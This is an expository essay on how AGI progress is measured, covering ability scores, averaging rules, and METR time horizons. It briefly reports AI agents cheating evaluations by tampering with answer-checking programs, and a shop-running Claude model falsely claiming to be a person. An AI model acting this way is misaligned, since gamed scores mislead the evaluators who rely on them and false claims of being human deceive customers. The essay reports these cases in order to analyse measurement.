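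Hendrycks and colleagues disagree with Burnell and colleagues about tools less than it first seems, because both groups let the rule vary by test. Burnell and colleagues generally recommend leaving a system's built-in tools on, but they accept that if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search and not its memory. Hendrycks and colleagues switch search off when testing for hallucinations and long-term storage, but allow it for questions about current affairs, because a frozen model could not know the answers.

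### Equal weights

Reynolds objects that, under equal weights, a system that cannot retain new information loses only a tenth of the total score. He doubts that such a system could count as generally intelligent. The system would not be AGI under the definition, since it could score at most 90%. But the objection does apply when the score is used to measure progress, because 90% suggests that the system is almost AGI.

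Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90% but no long-term storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited it, and they recommend reporting the whole profile along with the total. They also compare the mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts. This comparison fits poorly with a plain sum, where each ability adds to the total regardless of the others. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the sum for letting exceptional performance in one domain hide a complete lack of ability in another.

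Hendrycks and colleagues give each ability ten points because they don't know which abilities matter most in a machine. Among people, on-the-spot reasoning predicts results on other mental tests particularly well, which might justify giving it more weight. They give it no extra weight because this relationship need not hold for AI systems. They accept that other weights could be reasonable.

The choice of weights changes the total a lot. If long-term storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70% equally, GPT-5 would score 44% and GPT-4 would score 21%. If only knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning counted, GPT-5 would score 90% and GPT-4 would score 45%. GPT-5 is well ahead of GPT-4 under both weightings, so the comparison between the models is much more reliable than any claim that one of them is "halfway to AGI".

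Weighting the ten abilities equally also produces some odd weights for the skills within them. Planning, moving a mouse pointer quickly, reading a long document and keeping a musical beat are each worth one point. Few people would choose these weights based on how much each skill contributes to general intelligence. They result from giving every broad ability ten points to split among its skills, however many important skills it contains.

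### Scores since GPT-5, and a forecast

Nobody appears to have published an AGI score for a model released in 2026. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) also relies on the 2025 scores. The 57% figure therefore describes a model more than a year old and should not be taken as the current state of AI. Manual grading probably contributes to the delay, since someone has to show a new model films and faces and then return to them after two days' worth of experience.

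In the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues called a score of 100% "unlikely in the next year". That year has passed, but nobody can properly check the prediction without new scores.

Khoja estimates a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model with an AGI score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. This forecast is his own, not that of the 33 authors, though Dan Hendrycks helped with the article it appeared in.

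A threshold of 95% is slightly less strict than the definition. Because the points are whole numbers, a system that scores above 95% has lost at most four. It could still fail the hallucination item, for example, if it earned every other point. But it would need at least six of the ten points for long-term storage, so Khoja's forecast depends on advances in the one ability where GPT-5 had made no progress.

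Khoja and Hiscott support the forecast by examining the abilities where GPT-5 lost the most points. They ask whether closing each gap needs ordinary engineering, a "standard breakthrough" comparable to the first reasoning models of 2024, or a change as fundamental as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They expect ordinary engineering to close every gap except long-term storage, which they think needs a standard breakthrough.

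Their evidence is fairly good for several of the gaps. On MindCube, a test of remembering where things are in a space, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 scored 59.7%, though the pass mark on a version of the test is 90%. Anthropic's Claude models already hallucinated much less than OpenAI's. The start-up Sesame AI had better voice models than the largest companies, so the weakness in audio may have reflected those companies' priorities more than any technical barrier.

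They also argue that models struggle with visual puzzles mostly because of perception. On pattern puzzles like Raven's, leading models scored 15 to 40 points better when they were given a verbal description instead of the image. Enlarging an ARC puzzle without changing its logic also made models do much worse, although people would hardly notice the difference. If the models can already reason about the patterns, better vision could bring gains in both abilities.

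The argument is weaker for intuitive physics, where Khoja and Hiscott have no upward trend to cite like those for SPACE and MindCube. The IntPhys 2 benchmark tests whether models can tell if the events in short videos are physically possible. The pass mark is 85%, but the best models in 2025 did only slightly better than chance. Khoja and Hiscott expect general progress to help here too, though they acknowledge that researchers such as Yann LeCun think more fundamental advances may be necessary.

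Khoja and Hiscott's case for progress on long-term storage rests mainly on the attention the problem was receiving. Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had all recently spoken about memory or continual learning, and Amodei had suggested that models might update themselves while working. Interest from well-funded companies is a reason to expect progress, but it doesn't show how hard the problem is. Khoja and Hiscott call long-term storage the most uncertain of the gaps, so a 50% chance by 2028 seems to reflect a judgment about this one research problem more than an extrapolation from the rise between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

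### Human-level AI and "Replacement AI"

Khoja and Hiscott wrote partly in response to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had said that AGI was about a decade away. They wanted a definition that would let people compare such forecasts, though they admit that theirs may not match what Karpathy had in mind. Their definition also leaves out much that matters for jobs.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe their subject as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and say that the score does not directly predict automation. They use a separate term, Replacement AI, for a system that performs almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, making human labour economically obsolete. Replacement AI must also do physical work, which their definition of AGI does not require.

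The distinction answers the complaint that the score is a weak guide to economic effects, but it also means that a system could reach 100% without being worth using for paid work. The definition sets no limit on a system's cost, and although it tests whether a system can remember a procedure for a week, it doesn't test whether the system can do a bookkeeper's job for a year. Conversely, a system far below 100% could take over a great deal of paid work if that work needed few of the abilities it lacked.

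A model could also be dangerous while its AGI score was still low. Hendrycks and colleagues list several other kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including systems that can design pathogens capable of causing a pandemic and systems that can attack power grids or banks. Both could lack abilities that count towards the score, such as recognising a voice, keeping a beat or remembering a film from the week before.

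## Averages, weak points and the balance of abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues calculate the total as a plain average of ten scores, so a system with full marks on everything except storing new memories would get 90%. Other ways of combining the same scores would give it 38%, 25% or 0%.

The choice of rule matters when someone uses a total below 100% as a pass mark, a trigger for regulation or a measure of how far away AGI is. With a pass mark of 80%, this system would count as AGI under the plain average but fall far short under the other rules.

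### One formula for many averages

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, by the researcher Fares Fourati, keeps the ten scores but combines them differently. "Coherence" here means balance across abilities. The measure uses generalized means, a family of averages that differ only in an exponent, p. For n scores between 0 and 1, the formula is

M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p).

The formula raises each score to the power p, averages the results, and then takes the pth root of that average. The lower p is, the less a high score can make up for a low one. The last column of the table shows the result for a system that scores 90% on one ability and 10% on another.

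| Exponent | Kind of average | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | Add the scores and divide by n | 50% |
| 0 | Geometric mean | Multiply the scores and take the nth root | 30% |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | Divide n by the sum of 1/score | 18% |
| Minus infinity | Minimum | Take the lowest score | 10% |

(The formula divides by zero at p = 0, but its value approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0.) A system that scored 50% on both abilities would get 50% in every row, so the fall from 50% to 10% comes entirely from the imbalance between the two abilities.

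Fourati rejects the minimum as a measure of progress because it doesn't move until the weakest ability improves. He considers the geometric mean a good compromise, but instead of choosing one exponent he averages M(p) over every exponent from −1 to 1:

AUC score = ½ × ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1.

AUC stands for "area under the curve". He applied the formula to the scores in the first version of Hendrycks and colleagues' paper, which gave GPT-5 58%, a score later corrected to 57%.

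| Exponent | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 | 0% | 0% |
| **AUC score** | **7%** | **24%** |

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score much lower by AUC than by the plain average, but the relative improvement between them looks larger. GPT-5's plain average is about twice GPT-4's, while its AUC score is more than three times as high.

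Averaging over exponents still requires choosing how strict to be, because the score depends on the range of exponents used. GPT-5 averages about 46% over exponents from 0 to 1 and about 1% over exponents from −1 to 0. Its score of 24% is the midpoint of these two results.

### Calculating GPT-5's geometric mean

In the first version, GPT-5's ten scores were 90, 100, 100, 70, 50, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. On a scale from 0 to 1, the nine scores above zero multiply to

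0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.009072.

The remaining score, for long-term memory storage, is 0, which would make the geometric mean 0 regardless of the other nine scores. To prevent this, Fourati raises any score below 0.000001 to that value. The product of the ten scores is then 0.000000009072, and its tenth root is 0.157, or about 16%.

Splitting the root into two parts shows where the 16% comes from:

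0.009072^(1/10) × 0.000001^(1/10) = 0.62 × 0.25 = 0.16.

The nine other abilities bring the result down to 62%, and the floor used for memory storage then reduces that by three-quarters. With a floor of 0.01, the 62% would instead be multiplied by 0.63, giving a geometric mean of 39%. The table shows how all three totals change with the value used for memory storage.

| Value used for memory storage | Plain average | Geometric mean | AUC score |
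|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 (Fourati's floor) | 58% | 16% | 24% |
| 0.01 | 58% | 39% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 59% | 50% | 49% |
| 0.3 | 61% | 55% | 55% |

The last row is a scenario from the paper, in which a future model improves its memory storage to 30% and nothing else. Fourati takes the large gain as a sign that fixing one serious weakness can make a system much more robust. But most of the gain comes before the model can remember much. If GPT-5 earned only the single point for recalling a phone number, it would score 10% for storage. Its plain average would rise from 58% to 59%, but its AUC score would double, from 24% to 49%, and it is hard to believe that this one ability would make it twice as general.

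Fourati's floor largely determines GPT-5's geometric mean. Lowering it to a billionth would halve the mean to 8% without any change in GPT-5. Fourati says the floor is small enough not to affect the scores, but this is true only of the scores above zero. The AUC score is less sensitive to a very low floor, because the floor has little effect at exponents near 1, and it would stay at about 22% even with no floor.

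He also suggests reading the floor as the lowest ability that a test can detect. Since Hendrycks and colleagues award whole points out of ten, that would be 0.1 instead of the one millionth he chose. With a floor of 0.1, the 34-point fall from 58% to 24% would be only about 9 points.

If GPT-5's zero is exact because the model has no long-term storage at all, then its geometric mean is also exactly 0%, and the 16% comes entirely from the floor. Any measure of balance should lower GPT-5's score for this lack, but how much lower depends mostly on the floor, because the other nine abilities are only moderately uneven, with a plain average of 64% and a geometric mean of 59%.

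### Dividing abilities more finely

Fourati calls 24% an upper bound on GPT-5's general competence, because geometric means within each ability would lower the score further. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, GPT-5 earned full marks for deduction, planning and working out what others believe. It earned half marks for finding rules, which is worth four of the ten points. It earned nothing for adaptation, a one-point item in which the system must infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback. The weighted geometric mean is

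0.5^0.4 × 0.000001^0.1 = 0.76 × 0.25 = 0.19.

GPT-5's reasoning score therefore falls from 70% to 19%, mostly because of one item worth a single point. By the same calculation, a person who heard and spoke perfectly but could not keep a musical beat would score 25% for auditory processing. Dividing an ability into smaller parts gives a system more chances to score zero on one of them. This kind of score is a weak basis for an upper bound because it depends heavily on how finely the list divides each ability.

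The general argument for the measure is that abilities depend on one another. Fourati cites the correlations between people's abilities, and evidence that a limited working memory can hold back reasoning. But a correlation among people doesn't show that a machine needs one ability to have another. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing without storing anything, so at least these abilities don't depend on long-term storage in the way a person's education does.

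### The test on 17 benchmarks

The formula works with any set of scores. In a November 2025 revision, Fourati applied it to 17 benchmark results that Google DeepMind had published for four models. The benchmarks tested abilities such as answering science questions, mathematics, coding, reading charts, understanding screenshots and finding details in long documents. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest AUC score, at 67%. The other figures in the table are derived from the benchmark results in the paper.

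| Model | Plain average | AUC score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72% | 67% |
| GPT-5.1 | 58% | About 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | About 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | About 33% |

GPT-5.1 is slightly ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the plain average but behind it on the AUC score, largely because GPT-5.1 scored only 3.5% on the screenshot benchmark, where Claude scored 36.2%. No score was zero, so the floor had no effect, and the AUC score worked as intended. GPT-5.1's lower ranking is useful to someone choosing a model to operate a computer as well as answer questions.

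The percentages themselves mean less, because the benchmarks have no common human scale. One benchmark consists of very hard competition mathematics, and three of the four models scored below 2% on it. Many well-educated adults would also score close to zero, which would lower their AUC scores as it did the models'.

The choice of tests also affects the scores. None of the 17 benchmarks tests whether a model remembers anything from an earlier session. If an added benchmark did, and Gemini 3 Pro scored zero on it, the model's plain average would fall from 72% to 68%, but its AUC score would fall from 67% to about 31%. Fourati warns that no such percentage can represent progress toward AGI unless the tests cover every essential ability, and he notes that current tests often leave out long-term memory.

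### The comparison with ARC-AGI-2

To show that the AUC score measures something real, Fourati compares it with results on difficult reasoning tests. On ARC-AGI-2, the successor to Chollet's puzzles, one version of GPT-5 scored about 18% and another about 10%. These results are closer to GPT-5's AUC score of 24% than to its plain average of 58%. GPT-4's AUC score of 7% is also close to its score of about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of reasoning tasks.

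This evidence is very weak because it covers only two models, each compared with a different test, and the score on any test depends on how hard its designers made it. Scores on an easier set of puzzles would have matched the plain average instead.

The two scores were also unlikely to stay close. ARC-AGI-2 results were already rising quickly when the revised paper came out, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 4.9% and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, at 31.1%. Forecasters on Metaculus now expect nearly full marks before 2027. The puzzles don't require any memory of earlier sessions, so a model without such memory could solve nearly all of them. With Fourati's floor, however, that model's AUC score could not exceed 38%, even with full marks on the other nine abilities. The two scores were close in 2025 because GPT-5 was weak both at storing memories and at these puzzles.

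### A minimum on every dimension

Some proposals set a minimum for each dimension, so that strength on one cannot make up for failing another. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) uses both an average and a set of minimums. The scale, named after one that ranks civilisations by energy use, rates AI systems from 0 to 1 on ten dimensions, including autonomy, planning, memory, coordination with other agents and economic throughput. A weighted geometric mean gives an overall index, but a system's level depends on "level gates", thresholds it must reach on each dimension.

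| Dimension | Level 2: self-improving AI | Level 3: "baby AGI" | Level 4: full AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Planning | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Memory | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| Revising itself | Above 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Each level has further tests. To reach level 2, for instance, a system must keep at least 80% of its original performance for seven days while its software environment changes, without human repair.

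The index and the gates can rank systems in opposite orders. Suppose a software agent scores 1 on everything except memory, where it scores 0.5. With Chojecki's weights for software, its index is about 92%. A second agent that only just meets every threshold for full AGI has an index of about 80%. If both pass the further tests, the second agent is a full AGI and the first only reaches level 2. Only a minimum prevents strengths from making up for a weakness. A geometric mean penalizes the weakness, but strengths elsewhere can still offset it unless a score is zero.

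By default, a system scores 0 on a dimension of this scale if it does no better than a strong baseline, such as a well-tuned agent built on a single language model. Because the index is a geometric mean, a system that equals the baseline on one dimension and easily beats it on all the others would have an index of 0%. A geometric mean is informative only if zero means a complete lack of the ability.

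Chojecki's *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes an even stricter rule. It groups tests into families such as reasoning, memory and tool use, and takes a system's worst result in each family. To reach a level, the system must clear the threshold in every family, even after small changes to the tests. This makes it harder for a developer to succeed by preparing for one benchmark. But adding a test can lower a worst result but never raise it, and each extra test is another chance to fail through bad luck.

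The thresholds also need some justification. The table gives defaults that Chojecki expects particular fields to tighten. He illustrates the scale with synthetic experiments, so there is no evidence yet that a memory threshold of 0.85 separates systems that can do a job from those that can't.

Requiring a minimum score on every dimension makes it harder to claim AGI wrongly, but it also makes rules that apply only to advanced systems easier to avoid. Reynolds suggests, as an illustration, that a system should face quarterly assessments if it scores above 60% for breadth and above 0.75 on an index of how stable its abilities are. A system with 95% for breadth and 0.70 for stability would be exempt, even though a powerful but unreliable system may need more supervision than a reliable one.

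### Partial progress and blocked work

Averages are better for following progress. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, several abilities improved a great deal, but the minimum stayed at 0% because neither model could store memories. The plain average is also less sensitive to grading mistakes. If a grader wrongly denies GPT-5 its first point for storage, the plain average changes by one percentage point and the AUC score by 25.

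The case for minimums is that real work often requires several abilities at once. A travel agent who finds excellent flights but can't remember which client asked for which trip will send people to the wrong places, and getting better at finding flights won't help. Economists call this a Leontief structure, in which more of one input can't replace another that is missing.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) studies automation under this assumption. In its model, a job is a sequence of necessary steps, and a firm can assign each step to a person, a person using AI, or AI alone. Adjacent steps that AI does alone can form a chain. The gains from automation therefore depend on where the suitable steps fall in the sequence as well as how many there are.

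Suppose AI can do five of the ten steps in processing an insurance claim. If they are the first five, AI can do them in one run and pass the claim to a person once. If they alternate with steps that only a person can do, the claim changes hands after every step, and time spent on handovers and checking may cancel out the savings. Demirer and colleagues also find that a firm may do best to give AI a step that people do better, if this keeps a chain of AI steps unbroken. In practice, AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones, which is consistent with their model.

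A missing ability need not stop all the work, because a person can take over the steps that require it. Scoring a system by its weakest ability therefore understates how useful it is, though this is reasonable for a system that has to do the whole job alone. A plain average overstates a system's usefulness if the missing ability is needed at every other step. To predict how much work a weakness would block, an employer would need to know which steps depend on it and where they come in the sequence, which ability scores don't show, however they are combined.

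## Coherence over time: how long a task a system can carry through

A system can have every ability on a list and still fail at a long project because it forgets what it has tried, repeats an old mistake or drifts away from the goal. Ability scores barely test this. The long-term memory items in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition test whether a system can recall a story or a phone number days later, but not whether it can use what it remembers to finish a project. Researchers usually measure coherence over time by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks a system can complete.

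### One-second AGI, one-hour AGI, one-year AGI

*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) proposed replacing the single threshold for AGI with a scale of time. Ngo calls a system a "t-AGI" if it can outdo the majority of experts at most kinds of mental work when each expert has an amount of time t per task.

| Time the experts have | Some of Ngo's examples |
|---|---|
| One second | Recognising objects, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
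| One minute | Answering questions about a short text, looking up facts |
| One hour | Sitting an exam, diagnosing a patient, learning the rules of a new game |
| One day | Negotiating a business deal, reviewing a scientific paper |
| One month | Founding a start-up, writing a large software application |
| One year | Almost everything |

The time limit applies only to the people. The AI system can run for any length of time and in any number of copies, because Ngo expected that a system able to do a task at all could nearly always do it cheaply. In 2023 he thought existing systems were one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs.

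Ngo expected long tasks to be hard for AI for several reasons. People still struggle to stay on course over long periods, even though evolution presumably favoured those who could. The longer a language model works on something, the less its situation resembles anything in its training. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power and more time per attempt, so developers can collect fewer examples. He gave less weight to the possibility that current designs are simply bad at long tasks, since he expected researchers to fix that.

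In the comments, a reader who had helped design a new type of lidar (a sensor that measures distance with lasers) objected that tasks of the same length can differ enormously in difficulty. Summarising a 10,000-page book and doing original research on lidar might each take a person a month. The reader thought AI could soon do the summary, if it couldn't already, but that language models couldn't do the research at all, because he had spent his month building new concepts that existed nowhere on the internet. Ngo agreed that AI would not master all month-long tasks at once. But he replied that a passable summary would not be enough, because a t-AGI has to beat the summary an expert would write with a whole month to think about the book.

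Other objections concern the time experts spend learning before they attempt a task. A leading physicist can answer some questions about string theory in one second, but only after decades of study, so a "one-second task" may depend on much more than a second of thought. Another commenter pointed out that learning a profession takes more than a year, so a system could pass the one-year test and still be unable to learn new jobs.

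### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, turned a similar idea into a measurement. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current procedure.

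METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in one, two and four hours and a fourth gives up, the task counts as two hours long. An AI agent (a model with a harness) then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results to estimate the agent's chance of success at each task length, then reads off the lengths at which that chance is 50% and 80%.

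A two-hour horizon therefore refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's professionals come to each task without any background, like freelancers on their first day, so an experienced employee who already knows the project would need less than two hours for the same work.

METR also has a rule that addresses part of the objection about the long book. It counts solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people could share the work. METR reserves the term "long task" for work that cannot easily be split up. The typical example is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

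### The figures and the trend

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and remeasured 14 models. The table gives some of the results in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals for the new set.

| Model | Older tasks | Newer tasks | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
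| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. These figures depend partly on the choice of tasks; on the older set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, lowering its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

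Ngo guessed in 2023 that t would grow tenfold every 18 months, or double about every five and a half months. At that rate, AI would stay coherent over several days by about 2029 or 2030. In the same comments, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* forecast, expected growth to start slowly and then speed up, because systems that were good at half-hour tasks would help automate AI research. METR's shrinking doubling times look more like Kokotajlo's prediction.

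But part of the acceleration could come from the unit of measurement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take people two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of the time people need. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models' horizons passed through this range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so they grew faster in those years than the models' abilities did.

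METR has also been running out of long tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR estimated the times for 26 of those instead of timing people. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker where the work required judgment.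 For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful.

### What two points on the curve imply

METR's curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length. If h is the 50% horizon and t is the length of the task, the chance of success is

P(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^b],

where b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Two points are enough to work out b. On the older set of tasks, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so (27/289)^b must equal 1/4, and

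b = ln 4 / ln(289/27) = 1.386 / 2.371 = 0.585.

Every doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by 2^(−0.585), or two-thirds. For a 16-hour task, (960/289)^0.585 is about 2.0, so the odds of success are about 1 to 2, or a chance of about 1 in 3. The table applies the same formula to other lengths.

| Length of task for a person | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99% |
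| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 22% |
| 160 hours (a working month) | 11% |

A model with a 50% horizon of nearly five hours would therefore be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person seven seconds. This is a good reason not to treat a 50% horizon as the length of task someone can safely hand over to a model.

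The seven-second figure shouldn't be taken literally, though, because it lies far outside the two points used to draw the curve. METR doesn't report 99% horizons. To do so, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result. If a bug made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent would never reach 99%. Fithian's flat stretch also suggests that success on two-minute tasks may be little better than on half-hour ones. The predictions for long tasks are uncertain too. METR's interval for this horizon ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, which, even with b held constant, puts the chance of success on a 16-hour task between 22% and 54%.

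Because the curve is so shallow, a small change in the success rate changes the horizon a lot. Suppose an agent attempts 20 tasks that each take a person five hours. It completes ten, fails six, and gets a passing score on the other four by cheating, for instance by tampering with the program that checks its answers. Its success rate is 50% if the four count as failures, 63% if the evaluator leaves them out, and 70% if they count as successes. With Opus 4.5's value of b, counting them as successes instead of failures would raise the horizon from 5 hours to about 21. METR's staff look for such runs and rescore them by hand. METR's June 2026 result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored the cheating, so a single horizon for that model would mean little without the scoring rule.

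### Losing the thread, or meeting a task that is too hard

An agent can fail a long task for at least two reasons, only the first of which is a failure of coherence over time. It may have a small chance of going wrong in each minute of work, so a longer task gives it more chances to fail. Or the task may include something the agent can't do, in which case it would fail however well it kept track of its goal.

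Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that agents might have a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human, which would give each agent a half-life. The chance of success on a task that takes a human t minutes would then be 0.5^(t/h), where h is the agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon, where it succeeds 80% of the time, would be 0.32 times the 50% horizon for every model. For Opus 4.5 that would be 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27. Success falls off too early and then too slowly for a constant failure rate to explain it. A mixture of easy and hard tasks at each length would produce this pattern.

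Repeated attempts at the same task support this explanation. METR reports that on tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, which is close to GPT-5's horizon on the older set, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had had a 50% chance of success, six successes in a row would have happened on only about one task in 64. Most of the variation was therefore between tasks, not between attempts. A user who could recognise a correct answer and kept asking for new attempts would still not get one for about a third of these tasks.

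The mixed third still matters, and erratic errors may become more common as models work for longer. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Hot Mess of AI*, using the standard division of error into bias and variance. Suppose the right answer is 10 days. One model always gives 14, and another gives 6 half the time and 14 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 16, but the first model's error is all bias, because it is always wrong in the same direction, and the second's is all variance. They call the share of error due to variance "incoherence". This is a third sense of the word, meaning inconsistency between attempts, and is distinct from both coherence over time and balance across abilities.

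They found that this share grew as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models became more consistent on easy tasks, but often not on hard ones. These results are compatible with METR's, since a model can fail the same task every time but in a different way on each attempt. Users can reduce erratic errors more easily when the work is easy to repeat, because comparing several answers exposes many of them. Comparing answers helps little after an agent has already sent money or deleted a file.

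### Running a business

Most of METR's tasks end when the agent submits its work, but a business keeps running, and an early mistake can affect everything that follows. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested models on running a simulated vending machine. Each model started with $500, paid a daily fee of $2, and had to order stock, set prices and keep track of deliveries. None of these steps is difficult, so the test comes closer than most to isolating coherence over time.

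Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, ending with about $2,200 on average, compared with about $840 for the one person who tried. But its worst run ended with less money than it started with. Every model had some runs that went wrong, typically after it misread a delivery date or forgot an order, and some of these runs never recovered. In one, the model decided that the business had closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI. The breakdowns had no clear connection with when the model's context window filled up, so running out of room for its history doesn't seem to have been the main cause.

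Anthropic tried something similar with real goods in 2025, when a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The model found suppliers and answered customers but lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and staff repeatedly talked it into discounts. At one point it claimed to be a person who would deliver orders in a blazer and tie. Later in the year, with newer models and better tools, the shop mostly stopped losing money. Selling at a loss is more a sign of poor judgment than of lost coherence, though the two are hard to tell apart even in a very simple business.

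Both tests used models that are now well out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The tests still show that an average score can hide failures that would matter more to a shop's owner than the average does, such as abandoning the shop in one run out of ten.

### Time horizons in real research work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents succeeded at tasks from the company's own research. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks needing two to four hours of human work, and from 13% to 35% on tasks needing four to eight. If each October figure is placed in the middle of its range, a logistic curve through the two crosses 50% at a little over two hours. METR had already measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for a different company's model in the spring.

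The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks such differences discredit the benchmark as a guide to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he calculates that agents are 80% reliable on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an adjustment in the agents' favour for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's measurements to current models gives 80% horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

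Much of that difference may arise because METR times people who are new to a project, while a company's estimates presumably refer to staff who know it well. Naam mentions an estimate that an expert in the field can be up to ten times as fast as METR's professionals. If that figure applied in full, the remaining difference would be a factor of three or four. The rest could come from the messiness of real work, which METR has found lowers success even within its own tasks, or from the extrapolation, since nobody has reliable measurements for the newest models. The charts are therefore less wrong than Naam's title claims, but a company that read a 16-hour horizon as two days of its own engineers' work would be badly mistaken.

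OpenAI's figures also support the commenter who compared the long book with lidar research. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. The kind of work affected success at least as much as doubling its length did.

### Is the time horizon a dimension?

METR derives a system's time horizon from its results on tasks, and the horizon measures difficulty by how long tasks take humans. It resembles a score on a dimension because it is a single number with a natural unit and no upper limit, and it doesn't show which jobs a system can do. But a system can complete a task that takes humans a long time without having to stay coherent for long itself. Working out the shape of one protein in a laboratory could take a researcher months or years. AlphaFold predicts such shapes quickly, so its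 horizon on that task would be very long, although it pursues no goal over time. A test of coherence alone would keep each step easy and vary only the number of steps, as the vending machine test roughly does.

The horizon also depends on the set of tasks as much as on the system. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method beyond software to areas such as self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

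Ngo's definition accounts for breadth by requiring a system to succeed at most cognitive tasks. Suppose a system's horizons for five equally important kinds of work are 16 hours, four hours, one hour, ten minutes and one minute. A company could truthfully advertise the 16-hour horizon. But ignoring other differences between Ngo's standard and METR's, the system would be only a one-hour AGI, because one hour is the longest time at which it succeeds in most of the five. The t in t-AGI therefore reflects both breadth and coherence over time, while the breadth of METR's horizon depends almost entirely on which tasks are chosen. A definition of AGI could use either measure, but one that used METR's would need a separate requirement for breadth. Otherwise, a system that was excellent at programming but useless at everything else could meet it.

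## Throughput: speed, number of copies and cost

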